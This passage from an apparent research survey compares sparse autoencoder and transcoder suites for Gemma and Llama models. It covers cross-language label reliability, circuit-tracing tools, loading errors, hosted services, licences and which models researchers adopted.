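One of the probing tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single Gemma Scope latent scored 0.99 on English sentences, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase. Someone who read only the latent's label, "mentions of living rooms", would not have expected it to miss the phrase in French.

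Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied this problem systematically using Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Converting a sentence from one alphabet to the other changes only the script. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B with SAEs from Gemma Scope 2.

The first part of the study compared the latents active at the end of two sentences. Karne divided the number of latents active for both by the number active for either. If each sentence activates 20 latents and they have 15 in common, the overlap is 15/25 = 0.6. The average overlap was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 when an English sentence was reworded, and 0.50 when the language changed between Serbian and Russian. An English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it still had an overlap of 0.39, compared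 with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

Karne repeated this part on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope and found the same pattern. A change of script mattered least, and sentences with the same meaning overlapped far more than unrelated ones, especially in the middle layers. But the overlaps were lower, at 0.48 for a change of script.

The lower figure does not mean that Llama Scope is worse at finding meaning, because the models and SAEs also differ. The Llama model is less than a third the size of the Gemma model and splits text into different tokens. The Llama Scope SAEs had twice as many latents as the Gemma ones, with about 50 active per token compared with 10 to 20. More latents alone can lower the score. When Karne used 262K latents on Gemma instead of 16K, all the overlaps fell.

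The second part, which Karne ran only on Gemma 3, tested the labels. Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian version and whose labels described a topic. At layer 53 of 62, these latents missed a reworded English sentence 7% of the time and the Serbian versions 30% of the time (26% in Latin script, 35% in Cyrillic). Karne suggests that latents work best on the forms of language the model saw most in training, since Serbian is rare on the web and Cyrillic Serbian is even rarer.

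A manual check of 60 misses complicates this explanation, because in 42% of them the sentence did not contain the labelled concept. One latent labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on every version of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners except the one in Cyrillic Serbian. In such cases the label was already incomplete in English, so the miss is weaker evidence about the effect of language. The study is good evidence that labels are unreliable beyond the text they came from. Whether the problem is better or worse on Llama is unknown.

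### An experiment that would separate the suite from the model

None of these studies isolates the quality of a released suite from the language model underneath.

| Study | Language models | SAEs | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Pythia-160M | Their own and Gemma Scope | SAE design, width and sparsity |
| *AxBench* | Gemma 2 | Gemma Scope | Steering method |
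| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | Gemma Scope | Choice and labelling of latents |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Their own and Gemma Scope | Mainly the training text |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B and smaller models | Their own | Random seed |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma Scope and EleutherAI's | Model and suite together |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma Scope and Llama Scope | SAE probes against other probes |
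| Karne | Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope | Language, script and wording |

An SAE's scores can depend heavily on the model it is trained on. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports results for SAEs that were apparently trained with the same method and mix of text on two models of similar size. The SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B explained 78% of the variance with an L0 of 69, while those on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B explained 87% with an L0 of 65. If Gemma 2 is also easier to reconstruct than Llama, Gemma Scope could get better scores without being better made.

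Karvonen and colleagues warn that most SAEBench measures are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model, so running SAEBench on both suites would not solve the problem. They found this when testing SAEs on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights. These SAEs scored much lower than SAEs on the trained model on most measures, but not on targeted probe perturbation. That measure depends on how far a probe's accuracy falls, and probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy.

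A better experiment would be to train SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using both DeepMind's and OpenMOSS's recipes on each model. All the SAEs would have 131K latents, a width that both suites offer, and would be trained on the same public text. Each combination of model and recipe would need several sparsity levels, because many scores change with L0, and several seeds, to show how much of a difference is due to chance.

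Suppose the SAEs explained the following shares of the variance at the same L0:

| Recipe | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMOSS | 76% | 83% |
| DeepMind | 78% | 85% |

Someone who had only OpenMOSS's SAEs for Llama and DeepMind's for Gemma would see scores of 76% and 85%, and might credit DeepMind with the nine-point gap. The full table would show that seven of those points come from the model and two from the recipe. If DeepMind's recipe scored higher on Gemma but lower on Llama, neither recipe would be better in general. Researchers could use SAEBench's measures the same way, comparing the recipes within each model first.

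Retraining would compare the recipes, but people download the released SAEs, so the researchers should also test those on the same text as the new SAEs for the same model. For example, if the released Gemma Scope SAEs did much worse than new ones made with DeepMind's recipe, the training text would be the likely cause.

With three sparsity levels and three seeds, the experiment needs 36 SAEs for one site in one layer. Training all 36 on 8 billion tokens each would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations, including running the language models to produce the activations. This is roughly 3% of the compute DeepMind spent on Gemma Scope.

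## Transcoders and circuit tracing on Llama and Gemma

Llama had broader transcoder coverage than Gemma. Llama Scope has transcoders at two widths for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, while Gemma Scope has them only for Gemma 2 2B, with 16K latents in each of its 26 layers. The Llama Scope paper (He et al.) lists Gemma Scope as having transcoders for both the 2B and 9B models, but Lieberum et al. trained none for the 9B. On coverage alone, research that relies on transcoders should have settled on Llama.

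The Llama Scope transcoders are available to download, and they work. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured both widths, taken from OpenMOSS's Hugging Face page, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The narrow version had 52 active latents per token and the wide one had 53. In each, over 97% of the latents were active at least once on the test text.

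### From an MLP block to an attribution graph

An MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. A latent in an SAE on the block's output reads a weighted sum of all of them. Before the sparsity rule, its activation is

e · MLP(x) + b = Σ (e · wₙ) aₙ(x) + b

Here e is the latent's encoder row, wₙ is the direction neuron n writes in, and aₙ(x) is the neuron's activation, a nonlinear function of the block's input x. These thousands of nonlinear terms make the latent hard to trace back to earlier latents.

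With a transcoder, the researcher can skip the neurons:

1. Run the text through the model and give each MLP block's input to its transcoder. This produces a short list of active latents for every layer and token.
2. Treat each active latent i as adding the vector fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, where fᵢ is its activation and dᵢ its decoder direction.
3. For each active latent j in a later layer, take the encoder row eⱼ with which it reads the stream. The direct contribution of i to j on the same token is fᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ).
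4. Add an "error node" for the part of each block's output that the transcoder missed.
5. Connect the latents to the input tokens and the likely next tokens in the same way, then remove the weak nodes and edges.

Suppose latent i has an activation of 3 and the direction dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8), and latent j reads the stream with eⱼ = (1, 0.5). The connection strength is dᵢ · eⱼ = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so i contributes 3 × 1 = 3 to j. On another text, where i has an activation of 0.2, it contributes 0.2. The connection strength is the same for every text because it depends only on the weights.

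For a given text, the calculation holds fixed both the normalisation before each block, which rescales the residual stream, and the attention pattern, which determines how information moves between tokens. The result, called an attribution graph, can therefore show that information moved from one token to a later one, but not why the model attended to the earlier token.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* makes these graphs in a browser. In one featured example, Gemma 2 2B has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the model works this out in steps, the graph should lead from latents for Dallas through latents for Texas to the answer, Austin.

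### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Lieberum and colleagues compared Gemma Scope's transcoders with its SAEs on the MLP outputs of the same model. At the same L0, the transcoders raised the language model's loss more. This reversed what Dunefsky and colleagues had found on GPT-2 small. The DeepMind group offered four possible explanations:

- Transcoders might cope less well than SAEs with larger models or newer MLP designs.
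- JumpReLU might help SAEs more than transcoders.
- One of the two groups might have made a mistake in its code.
- Other recent improvements in training might favour SAEs.

EleutherAI reached a verdict that sounds like the opposite. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, recommend that researchers replace SAEs on MLP outputs with transcoders, preferably a new kind called skip transcoders. These add a linear path from input to output:

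output = D · TopK(Ex + b) + Sx + c

The matrix S is the skip connection. Without it, a small change in the input can move the output of a transcoder with 32 active latents in at most 32 independent directions, whereas the output of a real MLP block can move in many more. The skip connection models the part of the response that is the same for every input, so the latents only need to model the rest.

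The group trained all its networks with TopK and scored about 500 latents from each using EleutherAI's fuzzing and detection methods. The table shows the results for K = 32.

| Model | Network | Fuzzing | Detection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M | Plain transcoder | 0.85 | 0.79 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.73% |
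| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Skip transcoder | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.81 | 0.76 | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.53% |

The two groups' results are compatible. Paulo and colleagues trained plain transcoders only on Pythia-160M, where these also raised the loss more than SAEs did. EleutherAI bases its recommendation on how readable the latents are, which DeepMind did not compare, and on the skip connection, which Gemma Scope's transcoders lack. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes the earlier findings the same way, saying that the skip connection makes up for the plain transcoder's weaker reconstruction.

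The Pythia result also makes some of DeepMind's explanations less likely, because Pythia-160M is small and has an older type of MLP, and EleutherAI used TopK instead of JumpReLU and wrote its own code. Better SAE training is therefore the most plausible reason why Dunefsky and colleagues' early result did not hold up. The evidence is thin, though. When EleutherAI doubled K to 64, the plain transcoder's increase in loss grew to 1.46%, although more active latents should have reduced it, so that run may have gone badly.

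The large gap on Gemma 2 2B also needs caution because it probably overstates the skip transcoder's advantage. EleutherAI's Gemma SAEs were a weak baseline, explaining only 17 to 22% of the variance in the four layers it tested, compared with 58% or more for its Llama SAEs.

### How closely transcoders follow the model

A transcoder can predict an MLP block's output accurately but compute it differently from the block. In that case, the connections in an attribution graph would describe the transcoder better than the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined this problem in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Shabalin co-wrote EleutherAI's study, and Piotrowski helped build the main open tool for circuit tracing.

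Many of the latents were near copies of single neurons. In Llama Scope's wide transcoder, such copies made up 16% of the latents but 59% of all activations. In the narrow one, the figures were 39% and 65%. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP block in Gemma 3 4B respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron copies alone scored about the same, while the remaining latents scored about 0.05.

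These other latents may still be useful for finding concepts. Transcoders had latents for common two-word phrases such as "social security", which neurons almost never represented cleanly. But the low score is a reason to confirm any traced path by changing its latents and checking the model's output. The study tested only small changes to the input, so the match could be better or worse for large ones.

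In the same study, the best single latent in Llama Scope's transcoders scored 0.845 on average across the 113 probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, against 0.856 for the best single neuron. This was the smallest gap among the eight models tested, so poor quality is unlikely to be why researchers have passed over these transcoders.

### The models that circuit-tracer supports

The standard open tool is circuit-tracer, a library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed in the Anthropic Fellows programme. When Anthropic announced it in 2025, the graphs for Gemma used Gemma Scope's transcoders. According to a later review on Neuronpedia, the first supported models were Gemma 2 2B and a 1B Llama, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B.

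PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now lists transcoders for five groups of models:

- **Gemma 2 2B:** DeepMind's set from Gemma Scope, repackaged for the library, and two newer cross-layer sets.
- **Llama 3.2 1B:** one ordinary set and one cross-layer set.
- **Qwen 3:** five sizes from 0.6B to 14B.
- **GPT-OSS 20B**, an open model from OpenAI: one cross-layer set.
- **Gemma 3:** sizes from 270M to 27B, in base and instruction-tuned versions.

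Llama 3.1 8B is missing, even though Llama Scope's transcoders came out months before the library.

Hanna trained the Qwen 3 transcoders, which have 163,840 latents per layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them. The ordinary Llama 3.2 1B set has 131K latents per layer, K = 32 and a skip connection. These settings match those of the skip transcoders that EleutherAI released for the same model, so the set may be a copy. The Gemma 3 transcoders come from Gemma Scope 2.

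An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one MLP block. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one block and helps predict the outputs of that block and all later ones, so one latent can represent what several layers would otherwise repeat. Neuronpedia announced support for cross-layer transcoders in version 0.2.0 of the library, with sets for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma. The Gemma sets are from Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*.

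Early Llama graphs made with skip transcoders overstated how much of the computation was unexplained, because the library left out the skip connection when it calculated error nodes. Gemma Scope's graphs did not have this flaw. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, fixed it in version 0.3.1.

Circuit tracing takes a lot of computing time even on small models. *CodeCircuit* (2026) traced the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on a single GPU with Gemma Scope's transcoders, and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters to save time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the library to image inputs for Gemma 3, and one graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on an H100, a data-centre GPU.

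### Meta's study of reasoning errors

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2025) applied transcoders to Llama 3.1 8B without using Llama Scope. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, they investigated whether a wrong step in a model's written reasoning leaves a recognisable pattern in its attribution graph.

Meta trained a transcoder for every MLP block of the instruction-tuned model, each with 131,072 latents and K = 128. It may have made its own because Llama Scope's transcoders were trained on the base model and have about 50 active latents per token, which may be too few to replace all 32 blocks at once.

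The model then solved Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to label each step as correct or incorrect. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, they also checked the steps with a program and kept only those on which both methods agreed. They used circuit-tracer to build a graph for each step and summarized it with figures such as the number of active latents, their average activation and the density of connections. They then trained a classifier to predict errors from these figures.

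The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing scores 50%.

| Task | Wrong steps | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% |

Even on arithmetic, the classifier is far from a practical error detector. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it also had to flag 37% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 steps, about 120 would be wrong. The classifier would catch 114 of them and raise about 3,700 false alarms.

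The patterns also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57% on GSM8K, below the best simple method.

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two errors. In one, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The graph contained a highly active multiplication latent in the last layer. When the researchers set that latent to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected the other error by strengthening a multiplication latent. These two chosen examples show that such repairs are possible, but they don't establish how often the repairs work.

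Further training on chat data did not consistently improve the classifier. Transcoders trained on ordinary web text were good enough for this task, so Llama Scope's might have worked too, but Meta did not test them.

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that Meta released its transcoders and that Hanna and Zhao added TopK support to circuit-tracer in April 2026 so that users could load them directly. This gave Llama 3.1 8B support in the standard library a year and a half after Llama Scope's release, through a different set of transcoders.

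### Coverage, memory and software as causes

Memory requirements help explain why the library started with Gemma 2 2B. A transcoder has about as many parameters as an SAE of the same width. The table shows the memory needed for a full set of transcoders at two bytes per parameter, excluding the language model.

| Transcoders | Model | Latents per layer | Active per token | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
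| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 16K | Several levels | 4 GB |
| Llama Scope, narrow | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K | 52 | 17 GB |
| Llama Scope, wide | Llama 3.1 8B | 131K | 53 | 69 GB |
| Skip transcoders in circuit-tracer | Llama 3.2 1B | 131K | 32 | 17 GB |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 131K | 128 | 69 GB |
| Hanna | Qwen 3, 1.7B to 14B | 164K | 19 to 56 | 38 to 134 GB |

Gemma 2 2B and its transcoders need about 9 GB of memory, which fits on the free 15 GB GPUs on Google Colab. Llama 3.2 1B is smaller, but its much wider transcoders bring the total to about 20 GB, which is probably why the PyPI page lists a local GPU as a requirement for the Llama demonstration. Llama 3.1 8B with the narrow Llama Scope set needs about 33 GB. Gemma 2 2B fits on Colab's free GPUs both because the model is small and because DeepMind chose narrow transcoders.

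Llama Scope stayed out of circuit-tracer later, although there was no obvious technical obstacle to adding it. Memory does not explain its absence, because the library can keep part of the data outside the GPU and supports Qwen 3 14B, whose transcoders take up almost twice as much memory as the wide Llama Scope set. Circuit-tracer also handled JumpReLU from the start, because Gemma Scope uses it. Someone would have had to convert Llama Scope's files, as someone did for Gemma Scope's.

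Coverage was therefore not enough to bring researchers to Llama 3.1 8B. They also didn't need an existing suite to work on a model, since Hanna trained new transcoders for Qwen 3. Even OpenMOSS moved to a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, for its newer method, which adds attention to the graphs (Lin et al.).

Software support probably mattered more for people who use circuit tracing without developing it. They could trace Gemma 2 2B in a browser or with a few lines of code, but had to adapt the files themselves for Llama 3.1 8B. This support was itself partly a result of Gemma Scope, which gave the library's developers a complete, ready-to-use set of transcoders for a small model. Meta could train 32 large transcoders on its own GPUs, so it didn't have this reason to choose Gemma and studied its own model.

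## Demos, loading software and licences

Before Gemma 2 had an advantage in circuit-tracing software, it had one in tools for exploring and loading SAEs. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope with a browser demo, and the SAELens library could load the SAEs five days later. Similar support for Llama Scope took up to three months to arrive, and SAELens support for Goodfire's SAEs took more than nine.

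| Suite | Weights released | First hosted tool | Loading with SAELens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 31 July 2024 | Neuronpedia, same day | 5 August 2024 |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Neuronpedia, by about February 2025 | By 3 February 2025 |
| Goodfire | 10 January 2025 | Goodfire's own service, December 2024 | 27 October 2025 |

### Neuronpedia and SAELens

A downloaded SAE is a file of numbers that doesn't show what each latent responds to. Neuronpedia gives each latent a page with a label and the passages that activate it most. For example, GPT-4o-mini labelled latent 83,459 of the wide Llama Scope SAE at layer 17 "sentences expressing excitement and promotion of new products or experiences". The passages come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. An average latent in this SAE would be active on roughly 1,200 of those tokens. A rare one might be active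 on only a handful, which gives the labelling model few examples to work from.

On Neuronpedia, users can search the latents' labels for a word, or enter their own text and see which latents it activates. For some models, they can also steer the model's output. Neuronpedia runs the language model on its own servers, so users don't need a GPU or any code.

SAELens (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) is a Python library for researchers who want to run their own experiments. It lists published SAEs with each one's file location, layer, site and required settings. A researcher can load an SAE by name and switch to another suite by changing the name in the script. The library also comes with notebooks on loading, analysing and training SAEs. The same organisation runs SAELens and Neuronpedia, and Neuronpedia uses SAELens heavily, so a suite that works in one is probably easier to add to the other.

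### What researchers could do on release day

DeepMind offered early access to the SAEs on 19 July 2024, in *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs* (2024). In its launch announcement on 31 July, Google DeepMind (2024) linked to a demo on Neuronpedia. The demo introduced beginners to interpretability with examples from Gemma 2 2B, and had a separate page for advanced steering. Lieberum and colleagues also published two notebooks, one for loading the SAEs and one with code for training a JumpReLU SAE.

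Gemma 2 2B was released on the same day as Gemma Scope. Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) announced it in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* as one of three additions to the Gemma 2 family. Researchers could use SAEs with the 2B model from the start, whereas Llama 3.1 8B had been out for three months when Llama Scope appeared. This timing makes it hard to separate the appeal of the small model from that of its SAEs.

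Safety CLI's copy of the sae-lens change log, *Sae-lens*, lists the Gemma Scope SAEs under version 3.14.0. That version came out on 5 August, according to the package index piwheels (*sae-lens*). The update included DeepMind's default SAEs, so users did not have to choose among more than 2,000 files.

OpenMOSS released Llama Scope with its own loading library and described support in SAELens and Neuronpedia as in progress on the model card. It later added links to both. The SAELens link leads to version 5.4.1, from 3 February 2025, and OpenMOSS last edited the card at about that time. Support may have arrived earlier in the winter, but it came at most about fourteen weeks after the release.

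In the meantime, a programmer could still use Llama Scope, but would have to adapt any scripts written for SAELens and do without Neuronpedia's labels. Labelling all 32,768 latents of a narrow SAE would cost only about $7 at the prices EleutherAI reported, but the programmer would also have to run the model over millions of tokens, collect examples for each latent and set up the labelling. Someone who wanted to try out an idea in an afternoon had good reason to use Gemma.

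EleutherAI's SAEs worked with its own library from the start, and Neuronpedia has pages for both EleutherAI's 64x set and Llama Scope.

Neuronpedia's support for Llama Scope is uneven. Its page for the narrow residual-stream SAE at layer 4 shows the settings and lets users enter text. The page for the wide residual-stream SAE at layer 5, *5-LLAMASCOPE-RES-131K*, lets users browse and search labels, but not see the settings or enter text.

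OpenMOSS added a warning to its card against using the 32 wide attention SAEs because many of their latents are inactive. It reports the same problem in GPT-2 small and does not know the cause.

Neuronpedia also added Gemma Scope in stages, and had no pages for the three Gemma 2 27B layers until November 2025. In the same update, it replaced many labels for the 2B and 9B models, using a new labelling method designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The refreshed labels cover 26 Gemma Scope SAEs and none from Llama Scope, so Gemma users were still getting better labels more than a year after the launch.

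### How a loading error changes the result

A library can compute the wrong latents if it skips the scaling or the threshold, even if it loads all of an SAE's parameters correctly. Llama Scope needs both steps, while Gemma Scope's weights already include the scaling.

Suppose an SAE learned from activations multiplied by 10 and has a threshold of 0.5. For latent A, the encoder row gives 0.3 on the raw activation, and the constant is −1. For latent B, the row gives −0.05 and the constant is 0.8. The correct values before the threshold are

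A: 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2

B: 10 × (−0.05) + 0.8 = 0.3

B is below 0.5, so only A should be active. The table shows what happens when the software leaves out a step and sets only negative values to zero.

| Steps applied | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling and threshold | 2 | 0 |
| Scaling only | 2 | 0.3 |
| Threshold only | 0 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.75 |

Without the threshold, latent B is wrongly listed as active because it has a small positive value. If 1% of the latents in an SAE with 131,072 had similar values, they would add about 1,300 false entries to the 50 or so real ones. Without the scaling, the constants affect the result more than the text does. Latent B is then active instead of latent A, so a researcher who looked up the active latents would read the wrong label.

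The reconstruction needs the reverse scaling. Multiplying the input by 10 without dividing the output by 10 gives later layers a vector ten times too long.

These mistakes don't stop the program, because all the matrices have the right shape. A wrong width is more likely to cause an error. SAELens initially had the wrong width for the wide Llama Scope SAEs, but its developers corrected it, according to Safety CLI.

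According to Safety CLI, SAELens lets users leave activations unscaled, scale them by one constant for the whole dataset, or scale every activation to the same length. Llama Scope needs a single constant for each SAE. Scaling every activation to the same length would erase the differences in length between tokens that the SAE saw in training.

The library can also build such a constant into an SAE's weights. According to Safety CLI, this function did not scale the decoder's bias vector correctly until version 4.0.10, which was released on 30 October 2024, three days after the Llama Scope paper.

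Gemma users also encountered errors. In the same month, SAELens corrected the layers it listed for some newly added Gemma Scope SAEs. According to Safety CLI, version 4.3.3, from 12 November, fixed the encoding, saving and loading of JumpReLU SAEs. By then, Gemma Scope had been in the library for three months.

The problem lasted much longer for Llama Scope. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) report in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized* that SAELens 6.44.2 did not automatically apply the suite's thresholds or normalisation, so they wrote both steps themselves. Anyone who used that version without checking could have mistaken a loading error for a poor SAE.

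One way to check that an SAE has loaded correctly is to count the active latents and compare the result with the published L0, though a mismatch is not always a loading error. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi describes adapting Neuronpedia's tutorial to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using an SAE with a stated L0 of 68. On the first token of ShayanShamsi's text, 5,245 latents had an activation above 1. Over the next 63 tokens, an average of about 100 latents per token did.

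The loading may have been correct. The first token was probably the beginning-of-text marker, which often has unusually large activations. The SAE also came from the base model, and Lieberum and colleagues found that L0 fell when they scaled the tuned model's activations to the base model's average size. A beginner would struggle to tell these effects from a coding mistake.

### Goodfire's hosted service

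Goodfire's preview of September 2024 gave Llama users a way to steer in a browser, and it helped them choose what to change. For each word the model produced, the interface ranked latents by their estimated influence on the choice. Goodfire calculated this from the gradient of

logit of the chosen token − average logit of all tokens

where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. Goodfire added up each latent's gradients over all positions in the text and displayed the latents with the highest totals. It avoided using the log-probability because its gradient also includes latents that suppress other tokens, which made the list confusing. Subtracting the average kept out latents that raise the scores of many tokens at once.

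In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted programming interface for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

 

Researchers could use Ember to steer Llama 3.3 70B from their own code without running the model themselves. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 140 gigabytes, more than a single 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. Goodfire also offered an Auto Steer function, which chose latents and steering strengths from a short description of the desired behaviour. One example used three latents, including one for "business expansion", to classify the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy.

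For the first few weeks, users could not download the SAEs, so they could not measure reconstruction error or examine the latents' directions. Goodfire also filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs, which most affected research on harmful behaviour.

Goodfire made its SAEs available to download on 10 January 2025, but the common tools were slow to support them. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* at first let users browse the latents but not run new text through the model. SAELens added support for Goodfire's SAEs in version 6.19.0, on 27 October 2025 (SAELens, *Releases*, 2025).

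Neuronpedia began running the 70B model the following month "by popular demand", according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. It timed the launch for the period when authors respond to reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and enabled steering on 22 November. Users could send four prompts per request, each up to 256 tokens long. That is enough to test an idea, but processing 10 million tokens would take almost 10,000 requests.

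The same update added SAEs by Arditi and Chen for seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with steering. Researchers evidently wanted to study Llama chat models, but for most of 2025 the shared tools had little support for them.

In February 2026 Goodfire added a note to its preview post that the demo and the API "have been deprecated". Researchers could still use the downloaded SAEs, and Neuronpedia already ran the 70B model. But anyone who had built experiments on Ember had to rewrite them, and results that depended on functions such as Auto Steer became harder to reproduce. Gemma Scope's users faced less of this risk because they could download the SAEs from the first day.

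### Licences

Zhengfu He and colleagues released Llama Scope under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepMind released Gemma Scope under CC BY 4.0. Both licences allow anyone to use, change and redistribute the weights, including commercially, if they give credit and keep the required notices. But an SAE is of little use without the language model it was trained on, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 both have custom licences with more conditions.

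Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. Anyone who distributes a model trained with Llama's outputs must put "Llama" at the start of its name. It is unclear whether an SAE counts as such a model, but Llama Scope's name would comply either way. Google has no user limit or naming rule, but it reserves the right to restrict uses that it believes break its terms. Both companies ban a list of harmful uses and require people to accept their terms before downloading the models.

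Neel Nanda, whose team made Gemma Scope, described Gemma 2 as "about as open as llama". He is not a neutral source, but the licence terms support his view as far as research is concerned. Both licences allow an academic group to record activations, train SAEs, steer the model and publish the results. Llama's 700-million-user rule affects only a few very large companies, most of which have their own models.

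The weights of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B are available under Apache 2.0, so these models would have had the advantage over Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 if licence terms had decided which model researchers studied.

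## Which models researchers used after Gemma Scope

Many of the best-known SAE studies since 2024 used Gemma 2, although licence terms favoured neither Gemma 2 nor Llama. Few SAE researchers seem to have been working on Llama before July 2024, so Gemma Scope probably did not draw many of them away from it.

### GPT-2 small and Pythia before July 2024

The oldest sets on Neuronpedia are for much smaller models. In October 2026 the site still listed seven early releases of SAEs or transcoders, apparently six for GPT-2 small and one for Pythia-70M. They include Joseph Bloom's SAEs for every residual-stream layer of GPT-2 small, and sets from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The list has no dates but seems to run from newest to oldest, and EleutherAI's 64x set for Llama 3.1 appears above six of the seven.

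The list leaves out SAEs for models that outsiders could not download, such as Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Among open models, GPT-2 small was the obvious choice because it runs on a laptop and had published SAEs at every layer and site.

GPT-2 small is too weak for many questions that interest safety researchers. For example, it was never trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Gemma 2 2B has about 20 times as many parameters and still fits on a consumer graphics card, so it was a natural model to use next.

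Researchers had little time to move to Llama before Gemma Scope came out. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and EleutherAI had its first SAEs for the 8B model online by early July, about three weeks before Gemma Scope. The researchers who took up Gemma 2 had therefore mostly worked on GPT-2 small and Pythia before. This timing does not explain why so many of them chose Gemma 2 over Llama 3.1 8B, which was released in the same month as Gemma Scope.

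Some researchers still use the older models. SAEBench used Pythia-160M alongside Gemma 2 2B, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) included OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 in its tests.

### What usage counts leave out

Hugging Face's page for each paper lists the model repositories that cite it. In March 2026, eight repositories cited the Gemma Scope paper by Lieberum and colleagues. In June 2026, only one cited the Llama Scope paper by He and colleagues. The Llama Scope count is the later one, so the difference in dates doesn't explain the gap.

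These numbers are a poor measure of research use. A repository appears on the page only if its description contains the paper's web address, so the count misses any that omit it. Some of the eight may be Google's own, since it split Gemma Scope across several repositories. Most studies that use an SAE never upload a model, so they would not appear.

Download figures are unreliable for different reasons. By default, Hugging Face counts a download when someone requests a repository's configuration file, and a repository that holds only SAE weights may not have one. The count also doesn't measure how much research used a suite, because a laboratory might download it once and use it for ten papers, while an automated test might download it every night.

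Citations in papers are a better measure of attention, but they do not show which SAEs people used, because a citation count includes papers that only mention a suite. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes Alibaba's SAEs for its own Qwen models, cites both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope in a general remark about SAEs, but Alibaba's researchers did not need either suite for their experiments. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures reconstruction error on 44 released SAEs from Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 set, and on six more from Qwen-Scope.

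The most serious gap is that counting the users of Llama Scope misses the many people who train their own SAEs on Llama, and so understates how much SAE research uses Llama. Suppose that, out of 100 papers, 45 use Gemma Scope, 15 use Llama Scope, 25 train new SAEs on Llama and 15 train new SAEs on other models. Three times as many papers would then use Gemma Scope as Llama Scope, but 40 would study Llama, almost as many as the 45 that study Gemma.

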